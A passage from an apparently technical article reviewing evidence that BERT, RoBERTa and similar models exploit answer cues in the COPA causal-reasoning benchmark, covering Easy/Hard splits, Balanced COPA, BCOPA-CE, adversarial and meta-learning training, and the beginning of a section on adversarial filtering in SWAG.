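A simple calculation gives an idea of how many. Suppose there are three kinds of question. On R questions a cue points to the right answer, and the answer-only model is always right. On W questions a cue points to the wrong answer, and the model is always wrong. On the remaining N questions there is no usable cue, and the model guesses afresh in each run, so it gets one in eight of them right three times. Then:

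R + W + N = 500

R + N/2 = 298 (average number of right answers)

R + N/8 = 190 (questions right in all three runs)

The solution is N = 288, R = 154 and W = 58.

| Kind of question | Total | In Easy | In Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue points to the right answer | 154 | 154 | 0 |
| No usable cue | 288 | 36 | 252 |
| Cue points to the wrong answer | 58 | 0 | 58 |

These numbers are rough because the three models were trained on much the same examples, so their guesses were probably not independent. They still suggest that nearly a fifth of the Easy questions have no cue and were classed as Easy by luck, and that nearly a fifth of the Hard questions have a misleading cue.

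A model's score on Hard is a poor estimate of how it would do if COPA had no cues, because misleading cues lower the score of a model that follows them. The difference between its Easy and Hard scores is more informative, since cues affect neither score if the model ignores them.

By the same estimate, a model that followed a cue whenever there was one and solved 79% of the questions without cues would match BERT's overall score of 76.5%, but it would score 96% on Easy and about 64% on Hard. BERT's actual gap between Easy and Hard is 12 points, less than half as large, so BERT must often choose the right answer against the cue. A right answer on an Easy question is also weak evidence of cue use, since the premise points to the same alternative as the cue. Srikanth and Rudinger compared answer-only and ordinary models on inference questions and found that the ordinary models were generally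 more confident in the correct label, so the context contributed something even where the answer-only model was already right.

### Whether Easy questions are just easier

A gap between the subsets could also arise because the wrong alternatives in some questions are odd events, which would help any system, including one that has never seen COPA. The 2017 system is a useful check on this explanation. In *Handling Multiword Expressions in Causality Estimation*, Sasaki, Takase and colleagues searched 700 million web documents for sentences with patterns such as "B because A" and counted which words appeared in the causes and which in the effects. To score a premise and an alternative, their system averages the strength of the causal association over every pair of content words, one from each sentence.

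The system discards words such as "a" and "the", and it used COPA's development questions only to set one number in its formula, so it had almost no opportunity to learn the habits of COPA's writers. Yet it scored 6.3 points higher on Easy than on Hard, the same gap as RoBERTa's. If that difference is real, the Easy questions are easier for reasons unrelated to cues in COPA's training answers, and RoBERTa's gap might have the same explanation.

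The 2019 paper by Kavumba and colleagues contains a better control, although they included it for another purpose. BERT's general training teaches it to judge whether one sentence could follow another, so it can answer COPA questions without training on COPA. It picks the alternative that forms the more likely pair with the premise. Used this way, BERT-large scored 66.9% on Easy and 62.1% on Hard, and the smaller BERT-base scored 66.2% and 66.7%.

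Kavumba and colleagues also kept all of BERT-large's parameters fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output, using COPA's original questions. It scored 80.5% on Easy and 66.3% on Hard, which is 13.6 and 4.2 points higher than the version that had seen no COPA answers. The gap between Easy and Hard grew from 4.8 points to 14.2. The difficulty of the questions can't explain this growth, because the questions and the underlying network were the same. The classifier probably learned something from COPA's answers that helped mainly on Easy.

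The average gap across the three older systems and the two untrained versions of BERT is about 3 points. This only roughly estimates how much of a gap comes from difficulty rather than cues, because all five gaps are uncertain and come from the same 500 questions. Difficulty would then explain a quarter of fine-tuned BERT's gap and half of RoBERTa's. The evidence that BERT learned to use cues is therefore fairly good, but the 2019 results alone are not enough to tell whether RoBERTa did.

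### RoBERTa with very few training examples

*Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) provides a similar control for RoBERTa. Ordinary fine-tuning adds a final layer with random starting values, which must be trained on the task's examples. Prompting avoids this by rewording the task as a fill-in-the-blank problem, which the network was already trained on. For a film review, the prompt might be "I liked the movie. It was" followed by a blank, and the model chooses between words such as "good" and "bad". A prompted model needs far fewer examples, so it has less opportunity to learn a dataset's peculiarities.

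Kavumba and colleagues trained prompted RoBERTa-large models on 8 to 100 COPA questions, three times for each training set size, and scored them on the Easy and Hard subsets from 2019.

| Training examples | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79.1% | 77.4% | 1.7 |
| 16 | 77.0% | 77.4% | −0.4 |
| 32 | 77.7% | 76.8% | 0.9 |
| 64 | 80.2% | 78.1% | 2.1 |
| 96 | 83.7% | 80.4% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 84.6% | 80.0% | 4.6 |

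With up to 32 examples, RoBERTa shows no clear gap between its scores on the Easy and Hard subsets. This is evidence against the idea that Easy questions are just easier, at least for RoBERTa. The gap grows to 4.6 points with 100 examples. It was 6.3 points in 2019, when RoBERTa had about 450 examples and an ordinary final layer.

This would be expected if the model gradually learns the cues from COPA's answers. But with only 190 and 310 questions, a gap of 4.6 points has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so on its own it could be chance. The steady rise from 16 examples onwards is stronger evidence than any single row, and it agrees with what happened to BERT. Together, the experiments make it more likely than not that RoBERTa also picked up some cues in 2019, contrary to the abstract.

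### Shuffled words and cues that need the premise

The split into Easy and Hard can only reveal cues visible in the alternatives alone. Feng and colleagues showed that other cues may involve the premise. Kavumba and colleagues looked for such cues with their shuffled-word test, on which RoBERTa averaged 78%.

The paper then splits the test questions into those that most of its models answered correctly with the words shuffled and the rest. With the words in their original order, prompted RoBERTa scored 82% to 88% on the first group and only 54% to 58% on the second, depending on the number of training examples. The paper concludes that the model exploits superficial cues and barely beats chance without them.

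Shuffling the words leaves much more than superficial cues, so this result is less serious than it would be if only those cues remained. In the paper's flu example, a host cancels a party either because she worried she would catch the flu or because she was certain she had it. Even with the words shuffled, a patient reader can tell which alternative is about worrying and which is about being certain, and can answer correctly for the right reason.

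Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, built a program that rearranges a jumbled sentence to make it as likely as possible under a language model. They found that the words of an English sentence can rarely form another sentence with a substantially different meaning. Random shuffling lowered scores on nearly all the language tasks they tried, but putting the words back in a likely order with the program recovered most or all of the loss. Shuffling had therefore made the sentences harder to read without removing much of their meaning.

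Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, tested how shuffling words affects RoBERTa's answers on seven tasks, including COPA. They trained a model to restore the order of shuffled sentences. It succeeded 95% of the time on sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only one order makes sense, and 51% of the time on sentences like "Sam beats John", where two orders do. They then shuffled the words of questions that RoBERTa had answered correctly and checked whether its answer changed. RoBERTa tended to keep its answer when the original order was easy to recover, and to change it when the order was hard to recover. This pattern was strongest on COPA and BoolQ, a reading task.

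A model that used only superficial word cues should not behave like this, because shuffling keeps the same words however hard their order is to recover. COPA's sentences are also very short, averaging about six words in Chen and colleagues' sample, so there is usually little to unscramble. The 78% result is better evidence that COPA can mostly be solved from the content words than that RoBERTa solves it without any causal knowledge.

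Han and Wang found that a program that simply picks the alternative more similar in meaning to the premise gets 66.8% of COPA questions right, close to the 69.5% of their fine-tuned BERT. COPA's writers tried to prevent this shortcut by making the wrong alternatives related to the premise too, but evidently they only partly succeeded.

Han and Wang also tested whether models pay attention to which relation the question asks for. They set each test question to "cause" or "effect" at random, so that about half had the wrong label. They reasoned that a model which used the label should keep its normal accuracy on half of the questions and guess on the others:

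expected accuracy = ½ · normal accuracy + ½ · 50%

RoBERTa, which normally has an accuracy of 86.3%, had a predicted score of about 68% but scored 82.8%. BERT scored 69.0%, almost the same as with the correct labels. The 2017 word-pair system, which keeps separate counts for causes and effects, scored 61.1%, close to the predicted 60.4%.

So the networks' answers mostly didn't depend on the direction of causation, but many COPA questions can be answered without it. If people were asked for an effect of a broken toe and could choose only between a hole in a sock and a dropped hammer, most would probably still choose the hammer, because it at least has something to do with the injury. The formula is based on the assumption that a competent reader would have no preference, which seems wrong. Still, the result shows that a high COPA score, on Easy or Hard questions, is weak evidence that a model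 can tell causes from effects.

### Choosing questions by a model's failures

Another problem with the scores of 54% to 58% is how Kavumba and colleagues chose the questions. They collected the questions that RoBERTa tended to get wrong with shuffled words, rather than identifying superficial cues and collecting the questions without them. They then tested RoBERTa on those questions again. RoBERTa would probably score low on this set even if it had not relied on cues, because the selection favors questions it finds hard.

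The second group also has only about 90 questions, judging from the published averages for the two groups and the whole test. On 90 questions, a guesser's score has a standard error of 5.3 points, so 54% to 58% is compatible with guessing and also with some real ability. Because of how the group was defined, the models that saw shuffled words were right less than half the time on these questions. RoBERTa was right slightly more than half the time with the words in order, so it may have made some use of word order.

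*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied this selection problem with 18 networks and four other datasets. Phang and colleagues used each network in turn to remove the questions that were easy for it, then ranked all the networks on the remaining questions. When a network had been used as the filter, it dropped several places in the ranking, except for the weakest, which had little or no room to fall. The paper also examined inference questions that people had written to fool a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Most networks scored at about chance on these, but RoBERTa scored well below chance.

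They also found that filtering favours questions on which human annotators disagree. That is probably a minor problem for COPA, whose raters agreed on almost everything. The advantage or disadvantage that filtering gives particular models matters more, because the Easy and Hard subsets also come from RoBERTa's answers. An answer-only RoBERTa and an ordinary one share the same pretraining, so they may share biases unrelated to COPA's cues, such as a preference for more common events. These biases would lead to wrong answers more often on Hard questions, which could widen the gap between RoBERTa's Easy and Hard scores.

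Two of the results above suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Prompted RoBERTa had almost no gap with 16 examples, even though any leanings from its general training would already have been present. BERT, which was not used to choose the questions, had a larger gap than RoBERTa.

BERT may not be a fully independent check, however. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on more than 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. The 60% figure has no equivalent on COPA, where each question has only two options, so two models that are both wrong must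 agree. But if models share misconceptions to this extent, questions chosen because one model failed them are likely to be harder for other models too.

A fairer test would keep the questions fixed and change the training data so that the cues no longer predict the answer. If the gap then shrinks, neither the difficulty of the Hard questions nor the way they were chosen can explain the change, because both stayed the same.

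## Balanced COPA and retraining on mirrored questions

Researchers can make a surface cue useless, without deleting any questions, by adding a copy of each question that has the same two answers but is changed so that the other answer is correct. Any wording in the answers that points to the right one in the original then points to the wrong one in the copy. Niven and Kao did this in 2019 with a test of argument comprehension, and Kavumba and colleagues did it with COPA later that year. BERT scored no better than chance on the balanced arguments, but it learned COPA almost as well from balanced questions as from the originals.

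### Arguments with negated claims

Each question in the argument task has a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that connects the reason to the claim. If the claim is "you should take an umbrella" and the reason is "it is raining", the correct warrant might be "it is bad to get wet" and the wrong one "it is good to get wet".

The best of BERT's 20 runs chose the right warrant 77% of the time, compared with about 80% for people with no training in the task. Niven and Kao found this suspicious, because many of the arguments depend on background knowledge that nobody had supplied. When they gave BERT only the two warrants, without the claim or the reason, its best run still scored 71%.

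The task was easy to balance because each wrong warrant, combined with the reason, supports the opposite claim. For example, if it is raining and it is good to get wet, you should not take an umbrella. Negating the claim therefore makes the wrong warrant right. Niven and Kao added a copy of every test question with the claim negated, which made the word "not" and every other cue in the warrants equally common in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50.4%. They concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension".

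That conclusion is fair for the models they tested, but it doesn't follow that BERT could not have learned the task. In a correction published with their code, Niven and Kao explain that these models had trained on the original arguments and on copies with the warrants swapped, without any negated claims. BERT had therefore trained on data full of cues, and the negated claims appeared only in the test. They also mention other cues that involve the claim and the warrant together, which balancing the warrants does not remove.

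### How five writers mirrored COPA

Negation rarely works for COPA. If a stain did not come out of a shirt, it doesn't follow that somebody patched the shirt. Kavumba and colleagues therefore had to have a new premise written for each question. One of their examples is about the cause of an event:

| | Original question | Mirrored question |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | The stain came out of the shirt. | The shirt did not have a hole anymore. |
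| I bleached the shirt. | Correct | Wrong |
| I patched the shirt. | Wrong | Correct |

Five fluent English speakers with a background in language processing wrote 500 such premises, one for each development question. They were asked to reuse as many words of the original premise as possible, keep its length and style, and avoid slang. They also had to avoid any direct association between the premise and the correct alternative, and any words from the alternatives that weren't already in the original premise. Balanced COPA consists of the 500 original and 500 mirrored questions.

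The writers can't have followed the last rule very strictly, because "hole" and "patched" are closely associated, as are "trembled" and "nervous" in another published pair. Such associations were probably hard to avoid, since a premise that makes an unlikely alternative plausible usually has to mention something connected with it.

Kavumba and colleagues checked the new questions by giving workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk 100 original questions and 100 from Balanced COPA. Three workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted.

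| Questions | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Original COPA | 100.0% | 0.973 |
| Balanced COPA | 97.0% | 0.798 |

Fleiss' kappa is read like Cohen's kappa but allows for more than two raters. The difference in agreement is more informative than the difference in accuracy, which is only three questions and could be luck. If both answers were about equally common, the kappa values mean the workers were split on about 15 of the 100 balanced questions and only 2 of the originals. Half of Balanced COPA is original questions, so if the sample had the same mix, the mirrored questions were harder than the table suggests.

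Kavumba and colleagues admit that some mirrored questions are "a bit tricky at first glance". In one original, the premise is "I received a package in the mail", and the effect is that the package triggered the speaker's curiosity. In the mirrored version, the speaker received "someone's package" and took it to the post office, so a reader who misses the word "someone's" will choose the wrong answer. Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2022) still built on these questions in *COPA-SSE*, collecting 9,747 explanations from crowd workers for the answers to Balanced COPA and the 500 original test questions.

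### Why an answer-only rule scores 50%

On a fully mirrored set, no fixed rule that uses only the alternatives can beat chance. Let A be the correct alternative in an original question and B the correct one in its mirrored copy. If the rule chooses A with probability p (0 or 1 for a rule with no random element), it is right with probability p on the original and 1 − p on the copy, so its expected accuracy over the pair is 1/2.

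The rule expects to score p on the original question. The mirrored question has the same alternatives and also asks for a cause if the original did, so the rule receives exactly the same input and again chooses A with probability p. This time B is correct, so it expects to score 1 − p. For the two questions together:

p + (1 − p) = 1

The rule therefore gets one answer right in every pair, so its accuracy is exactly 50%. If the rule has a random element, its accuracy is 50% on average.

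The proof holds for any fixed rule, whether it counts words, measures length, estimates which event is more common or is an enormous neural network. The rule must be fixed because a program that stored its answer to the first question of a pair could choose the other alternative the second time. Niven and Kao's results agree with the proof. Given only the warrants of their mirrored test, BERT averaged 50.1%, and its best run scored 50.2%.

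Mirroring also stops a network from gaining anything by learning these cues. Suppose that a network's reading of the premise favours the correct alternative by a margin m in both questions, and that a cue adds d to the score of A. The cue helps in the original question and hurts in the mirrored one, so the training loss for the pair is:

loss = log(1 + e^−(m + d)) + log(1 + e^−(m − d))

The function log(1 + e^−x) is convex, so its average at two points is never below its value at their midpoint. The loss is therefore smallest when d = 0, and training pushes the network to ignore the cue even if it already makes good use of the premise.

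Kavumba and colleagues mirrored only the development questions, which they used for training. They tested every model on the original 500 test questions, where the alternatives still contain cues to the correct answer, so the 50% guarantee does not apply. Their experiment measures how a model performs on questions with the usual cues after training on questions where those cues did not predict the answer.

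### The results of retraining

Kavumba and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on Balanced COPA and left the test questions and the Easy and Hard subsets unchanged. They kept both questions of each mirrored pair together in either the training set or the validation set, because splitting a pair would have brought back the imbalance. Balanced COPA has twice as many questions as the original development set, so they also trained models on half of it.

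| Model | Training data | All 500 | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Original COPA | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% | 12.0 |
| BERT-large | Balanced COPA | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% | 0.3 |
| BERT-large | Half of Balanced COPA | 74.3% | 76.8% | 72.8% | 4.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | Original COPA | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% | 6.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | Balanced COPA | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% | −0.1 |
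| RoBERTa-large | Half of Balanced COPA | 86.1% | 87.4% | 85.4% | 2.0 |

With balanced training, both gaps nearly disappeared. BERT got about 17 fewer Easy questions right and about 8 more Hard ones. This is good evidence that the original training had taught BERT to use cues, and that most of its score did not depend on them.

RoBERTa's gap also disappeared once the cues no longer predicted the answer in training. If RoBERTa had already been ignoring the cues, as the paper's abstract suggests, training without predictive cues would have had little effect on the gap.

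The half-size control separates the effect of balancing from the effect of having twice as many questions. With about 500 training questions in both cases, balancing improved the Hard scores by only 0.9 points for BERT and 0.1 for RoBERTa, much less than the variation between runs. The Easy scores fell by 7.1 and 4.2 points. Balancing alone therefore mostly removed an unfair advantage on Easy questions. Most of the improvement on Hard came from the additional questions, although half of Balanced COPA has fewer distinct alternatives to learn from, which may have held back the models trained on it.

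Later experiments showed the same pattern. Kavumba and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2021 with two sizes of RoBERTa, and Han and Wang ran it with four networks, averaging up to 20 runs of each. The gaps for Han and Wang's models are calculated as before.

| Model | Experiment | All 500, original training | All 500, balanced training | Gap, original training | Gap, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
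| RoBERTa-base | Kavumba and colleagues, 2021 | 74.6% | 78.2% | 8.7 | 0.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | Kavumba and colleagues, 2021 | 86.4% | 88.8% | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| BERT-large | Han and Wang | 69.5% | 70.0% | 20.8 | 0.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | Han and Wang | 86.3% | 87.3% | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | Han and Wang | 88.0% | 87.9% | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| DeBERTa-large | Han and Wang | 91.6% | 91.8% | 7.9 | 3.4 |

In every case, the gap shrank and the overall score hardly fell. The six experiments share test questions and some of the networks, so they are not independent confirmations, but they still make it very unlikely that the 2019 result was a chance outcome of three training runs.

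### Fixed networks and sensitivity to words

The 2019 paper contains two further analyses of what balanced training changes. In one, Kavumba and colleagues repeated their test of a simple classifier on top of a fixed network, this time training it on balanced questions. For BERT, balanced training reduced the gap between Easy and Hard scores from 14.2 points to 3.5, while the overall score fell from 71.7% to 70.5%. For RoBERTa, the overall score stayed almost the same (76.4% and 76.7%), but the gap went from 5.2 points in favour of Easy to 5.5 points in favour of Hard. With so few questions, a gap of that size could be chance, so it is not good evidence that Hard questions suit RoBERTa better.

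Even before fine-tuning, both networks' outputs evidently contain enough information to solve many COPA questions without the cues. Fine-tuning with the same balanced questions raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 76.7% to 89.0%.

The other analysis measured how strongly each word influences the score. For a word t, the sensitivity is the size of the gradient of the score with respect to that word's representation, as a share of the total for all words in the input:

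s_t = ‖g_t‖ / Σ ‖g_t′‖

The gradient g_t measures how much the score would change if the word's representation changed slightly. BERT's average sensitivity fell most for these five cue words after balanced training.

| Word | Productivity | Sensitivity, original training | Sensitivity, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 25% | 7.98% | 4.84% |
| mother | 75% | 5.16% | 3.95% |
| went | 73% | 6.00% | 5.15% |
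| down | 71% | 5.52% | 4.93% |
| into | 40% | 4.07% | 3.51% |

Four of the five are quite strong cues for or against an alternative, as one would expect if BERT had been using them. But the table shows only the largest decreases, and Kavumba and colleagues found a less clear pattern among weaker cues and none for RoBERTa. A network may also be sensitive to a word such as "mother" for a good reason, because it matters who did what. This analysis adds a little support to the retraining results but would not be convincing alone.

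### Why COPA and the argument task gave different results

Kavumba and colleagues offer two explanations for why BERT learned balanced COPA but failed on the balanced arguments. The argument task may be harder, since it needs world knowledge and several steps of reasoning, while programs that only measure word association do fairly well on COPA. BERT is also known to handle negation badly, and Niven and Kao balanced their data by negating claims, so BERT may have had trouble telling a question from its copy.

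Both explanations are plausible, but the experimental designs alone gave reason to expect different results. Niven and Kao trained models on data with cues and tested them on data without cues, which measures how far a model depends on the cues it has learned. Kavumba and colleagues did the reverse, which measures whether a model can learn the task when cues are no help.

*Improving Commonsense Causal Reasoning by Adversarial Training and Data Augmentation* (Staliūnaitė, Gorinski and Iacobacci, 2021) provides a fairer comparison. RoBERTa-large, trained on 400 original COPA questions, averaged 81.7% on balanced questions and about 86% on ordinary COPA questions. A model that depended entirely on cues in the alternatives would have scored 50% on the balanced questions.

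Judging from the published scores, the balanced test probably had 200 questions. If half of them were originals and RoBERTa did as well on those as usual, it got about 78% of the mirrored questions right. The shortfall may come partly from misleading cues and partly from the mirrored questions being harder, as they were for people. Either way, RoBERTa had learned much more than cues from the original data. This doesn't settle why BERT failed on the arguments, since RoBERTa is the stronger network.

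### Other ways to train against surface cues

Writing 500 new premises by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers looked for easier remedies. Staliūnaitė and colleagues generated extra training questions automatically. One method replaced words with synonyms and kept the versions that a trained model got wrong after answering the original correctly. This produced 76 new questions, but some were poor. For example, one changed "The skunk sprayed the dog" to "The lowlife sprayed the dog".

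Their other method started with sentences from the web of the form "A because B". To get a wrong alternative, they removed everything after A, added "And", and had the language model GPT-2 continue the text. The continuation usually describes something that happens after A, so it is related to A without being its cause. This is close to the original rule for writing COPA's wrong alternatives.

Training on the synonym questions raised RoBERTa's average on the balanced test from 81.7% to 82.8%, and training on the GPT-2 questions raised it to 83.9%. Scores on ordinary COPA questions also rose, in some cases by more. Staliūnaitė and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the models rely less on surface cues, but better training in general would explain it equally well.

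In 2021, Kavumba and colleagues tried a more direct method, adversarial training. They attached a second classifier to RoBERTa to predict the correct answer from RoBERTa's representation of the alternatives alone. They trained this classifier in the usual way but reversed the sign of its gradient before passing it to RoBERTa. Each update therefore changed RoBERTa to make the classifier's task harder, while ordinary training continued to improve RoBERTa's own answers. In principle, this removes the cues from RoBERTa's representations.

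With this method, RoBERTa-large's score on COPA fell from 86.4% to 61.6%, and the gap between its Easy and Hard scores grew from 6.6 to 13.5 points. Kavumba and colleagues had expected some loss because earlier work on inference had found one. A likely reason is that cue words also carry the answer's meaning, so a network that hides the cue may lose information needed to compare the answer with the premise.

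Their own proposal was meta-learning, which adjusts a model according to how well it performs after further training. They used 450 original COPA questions and 100 balanced ones. Each round has four steps:

1. Start from the current parameters, θ.
2. Make a temporary copy and train it for k steps on small random batches of original questions, which contain cues.
3. Measure the error of the trained copy on a batch of balanced questions.
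4. Discard the copy and change θ in the direction that would reduce that error.

In symbols, with θ₀ = θ at the start of each round, the temporary steps and the lasting update are:

θ_i = θ_(i−1) − α ∇L(θ_(i−1); original questions), for i = 1, …, k

θ ← θ − β ∇L(θ_k; balanced questions)

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and α and β are the step sizes. If the copy picked up cues in step 2, it will make mistakes in step 3, and the update in step 4 should change θ so that later copies are less likely to pick them up. An exact version would also account for how a change in θ affects all k temporary steps. That takes too much memory for a large network, so Kavumba and colleagues used an approximation that needs only the gradient at the end.

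| Model | Training | Easy | Hard | All 500 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | Original COPA | 90.5% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 6.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | Adversarial | 70.0% | 56.5% | 61.6% | 13.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | Balanced COPA | 90.0% | 88.1% | 88.8% | 1.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | Meta-learning | 92.6% | 89.7% | 90.8% | 2.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | Original COPA | 80.0% | 71.3% | 74.6% | 8.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | Adversarial | 76.3% | 57.0% | 64.4% | 19.3 |
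| RoBERTa-base | Balanced COPA | 78.4% | 78.1% | 78.2% | 0.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | Meta-learning | 87.9% | 78.4% | 82.0% | 9.5 |

In *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons*, meta-learning gave the best overall scores with at most a fifth as many mirrored premises. But it did not clearly make the model rely less on cues. RoBERTa-base improved about as much on Easy as on Hard, and the gap between them was slightly larger than with ordinary training. The model seems to have become better at COPA in general while still benefiting from cues.

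Kavumba and colleagues also did not report an important control, a model trained in the ordinary way on the same 550 questions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from meta-learning and how much from the balanced questions. In the approximate version, the original questions never change θ directly, because every lasting update follows a gradient from balanced questions.

They then applied the method to Commonsense Explanation, which has no mirrored questions. They replaced the 100 balanced questions with 288 Hard and 288 Easy ones, sorted by whether an answer-only model could solve them. RoBERTa-large improved from 79.1% to 87.1% on Hard and from 98.0% to 98.9% on Easy. RoBERTa-base improved from 62.1% to 78.6% on Hard and from 95.0% to 97.6% on Easy. The gaps between Easy and Hard did shrink here, but they remained large, at about 12 points for RoBERTa-large and 19 for RoBERTa-base.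 Adversarial training again made results worse, lowering Hard scores to 59.0% for RoBERTa-large and 54.8% for RoBERTa-base.

### Similarity between premise and answer

Mirroring only neutralises cues that can be detected without the premise. In the shirt example, "stain" goes with "bleached" and "hole" goes with "patched", so a program that matches associated words gets both questions right. Balanced training may even encourage this word matching, because the two questions in a pair differ only in which alternative matches the premise.

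Han and Wang tested for such a tendency by adding the premise itself as a third choice in each test question. An event can't be its own cause or effect, so this choice should not tempt anyone who understands the question, but no other sentence is as similar to the premise. For comparison, they also tried a wrong alternative taken at random from another question.

| Model | Training | Random third choice | Premise as third choice | Drop |
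|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Original COPA | 59.3% | 11.6% | 47.6 |
| BERT-large | Balanced COPA | 63.3% | 13.0% | 50.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | Original COPA | 83.3% | 66.7% | 16.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | Balanced COPA | 85.6% | 65.7% | 19.9 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | Original COPA | 86.7% | 71.9% | 14.7 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | Balanced COPA | 86.4% | 61.2% | 25.2 |
| DeBERTa-large | Original COPA | 90.8% | 77.9% | 12.9 |
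| DeBERTa-large | Balanced COPA | 91.1% | 78.9% | 12.2 |

The 2017 word-pair system was unaffected, scoring 70.1% and 70.5%. BERT, by contrast, usually chose the premise as its own cause or effect. Nothing in COPA's training data trains a network to reject a repeated sentence, so this result supports the claim that similarity raises an alternative's score more strongly than the claim that similarity decides ordinary questions. Han and Wang also conclude that balanced training makes the problem worse. The difference is large for ALBERT but only about three points for BERT and RoBERTa, and it is slightly reversed for DeBERTa.

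### BCOPA-CE and the direction of causation

Han and Wang's second test, BCOPA-CE, uses more natural questions. They took the premise and correct answer from each of the 500 COPA test questions and had five people write a cause if the original question asked for an effect, or an effect if it asked for a cause. Each premise then had one plausible cause and one plausible effect, which became the two alternatives. Asking for the cause and then the effect of each premise gives 1,000 questions.

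For the premise "The accident was my fault", the alternatives are "I felt guilty" and "I was absent-minded". Feeling guilty is the effect and absent-mindedness is the cause. Both fit the topic, so a reader has to tell cause from effect.

A stronger version of the proof for mirrored questions holds for this set. The two questions about a premise differ only in whether they ask for a cause or an effect. Any fixed rule that ignores this difference gives the same answer to both and scores exactly 50%, even if it takes full account of the premise and both alternatives. The majority answers of three-person groups were right on 99% of the new questions that kept the original answer and on all of those where the new event was correct, compared with 98% of ordinary COPA questions.

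The networks did much worse:

| Model | Ordinary COPA test, original training | BCOPA-CE, original training | BCOPA-CE, balanced training | BCOPA-CE, original training with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 69.5% | 51.5% | 51.1% | 64.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 86.3% | 73.0% | 69.2% | 83.9% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 88.0% | 80.5% | 71.4% | 86.7% |
| DeBERTa-large | 91.6% | 72.3% | 69.8% | 86.3% |

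BERT scored close to chance. RoBERTa's 73.0% overstates its ability to tell cause from effect, because a model that ignores the direction of causation still gets half the questions right. If RoBERTa answered both questions correctly for some premises and gave the same answer twice for all the others, its score means that it told cause from effect for only 46% of the premises.

Balanced training lowered all four scores, by as much as 9 points for ALBERT. A mirrored COPA question always asks for the same relation, cause or effect, as its original, so the extra 500 questions train a network further in matching premises with alternatives but do little to train it in the direction of the relation. Models trained on Balanced COPA therefore rely less on cues in the answers but are no better at telling causes from effects.

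The last column shows the effect of a penalty that Han and Wang added to the training loss:

L = 0.99 · L_CE + 0.01 · (z₀ʳ − z₁ʳ)²

L_CE is the usual loss, and z₀ʳ and z₁ʳ are the scores of the two alternatives when the cause and effect are entered in the wrong order, which amounts to asking the opposite question. The penalty pushes these two scores together. This relies on the same doubtful assumption as the test with random question types, that neither alternative would then be preferable. Even so, with training on only the original COPA questions, the penalty raised RoBERTa's score on BCOPA-CE by 10.9 points and DeBERTa's by 14.0. The networks could therefore learn much more about the direction of causation than ordinary training had required.

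Han and Wang's figures don't support their suggestion that the penalty also reduces reliance on unbalanced words. They cite a rise of one to two points in the Hard scores, but the Easy scores calculated from their figures also rose or stayed about the same. With the penalty, the gap between Easy and Hard scores was 19.7 points for BERT and 8.4 for RoBERTa, almost exactly what it was without the penalty. Mirrored premises and the penalty seem to correct different faults.

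### Separating the pairs in CausalFlip

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) uses paired questions in a harsher way, putting one question of each pair in the training data and the other in the test data. Each question is about three events, such as the monsoon season, umbrella sales and traffic jams. One question asks whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season, and the answer is no. Its partner asks whether the monsoon season will increase both umbrella sales and traffic jams, and the answer is yes.

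A model that has trained on one question in a pair and answers the other by its resemblance to the first will give the same answer and be wrong. The test therefore penalises relying on similarity between questions, whereas Balanced COPA only makes cues in the alternatives useless. Wang and colleagues added an equal number of pairs with a different causal structure and reversed answers, to stop models from learning that one form of question always has the answer "yes".

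Large language models fine-tuned only on the answers performed poorly, and training on intermediate reasoning steps helped. Models that wrote out their reasoning lost more accuracy when an irrelevant passage came before it than models that had learned to answer without writing out the steps. A low score here is harder to interpret than one on BCOPA-CE, because a model that generalises from the events in the training data will learn the wrong answer. It shows that similar examples can mislead a model, which is a different failing from being unable to tell a cause from an effect.

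## Adversarial filtering in HellaSwag and WinoGrande

Mirroring requires someone to write every new premise, and it neutralises cues only in the part of the question that stays the same. Adversarial filtering takes less labour, and its users don't have to know what the cues are. They train a model on part of a dataset, find the questions in the rest that it answers easily or the wrong answers that it easily rejects, and delete or replace them. After enough rounds, the dataset should contain no cues that this model can exploit. Two of the best-known commonsense benchmarks, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, were built this way.

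### SWAG and its machine-written endings

Adversarial filtering began with *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 113,000 questions made from pairs of consecutive video captions. Each question gives the first caption and the subject of the second, and the task is to choose which of four endings comes next. The right ending usually comes from the real caption. A small language model wrote the wrong endings, so the habits of people who invent wrong answers could not become cues.

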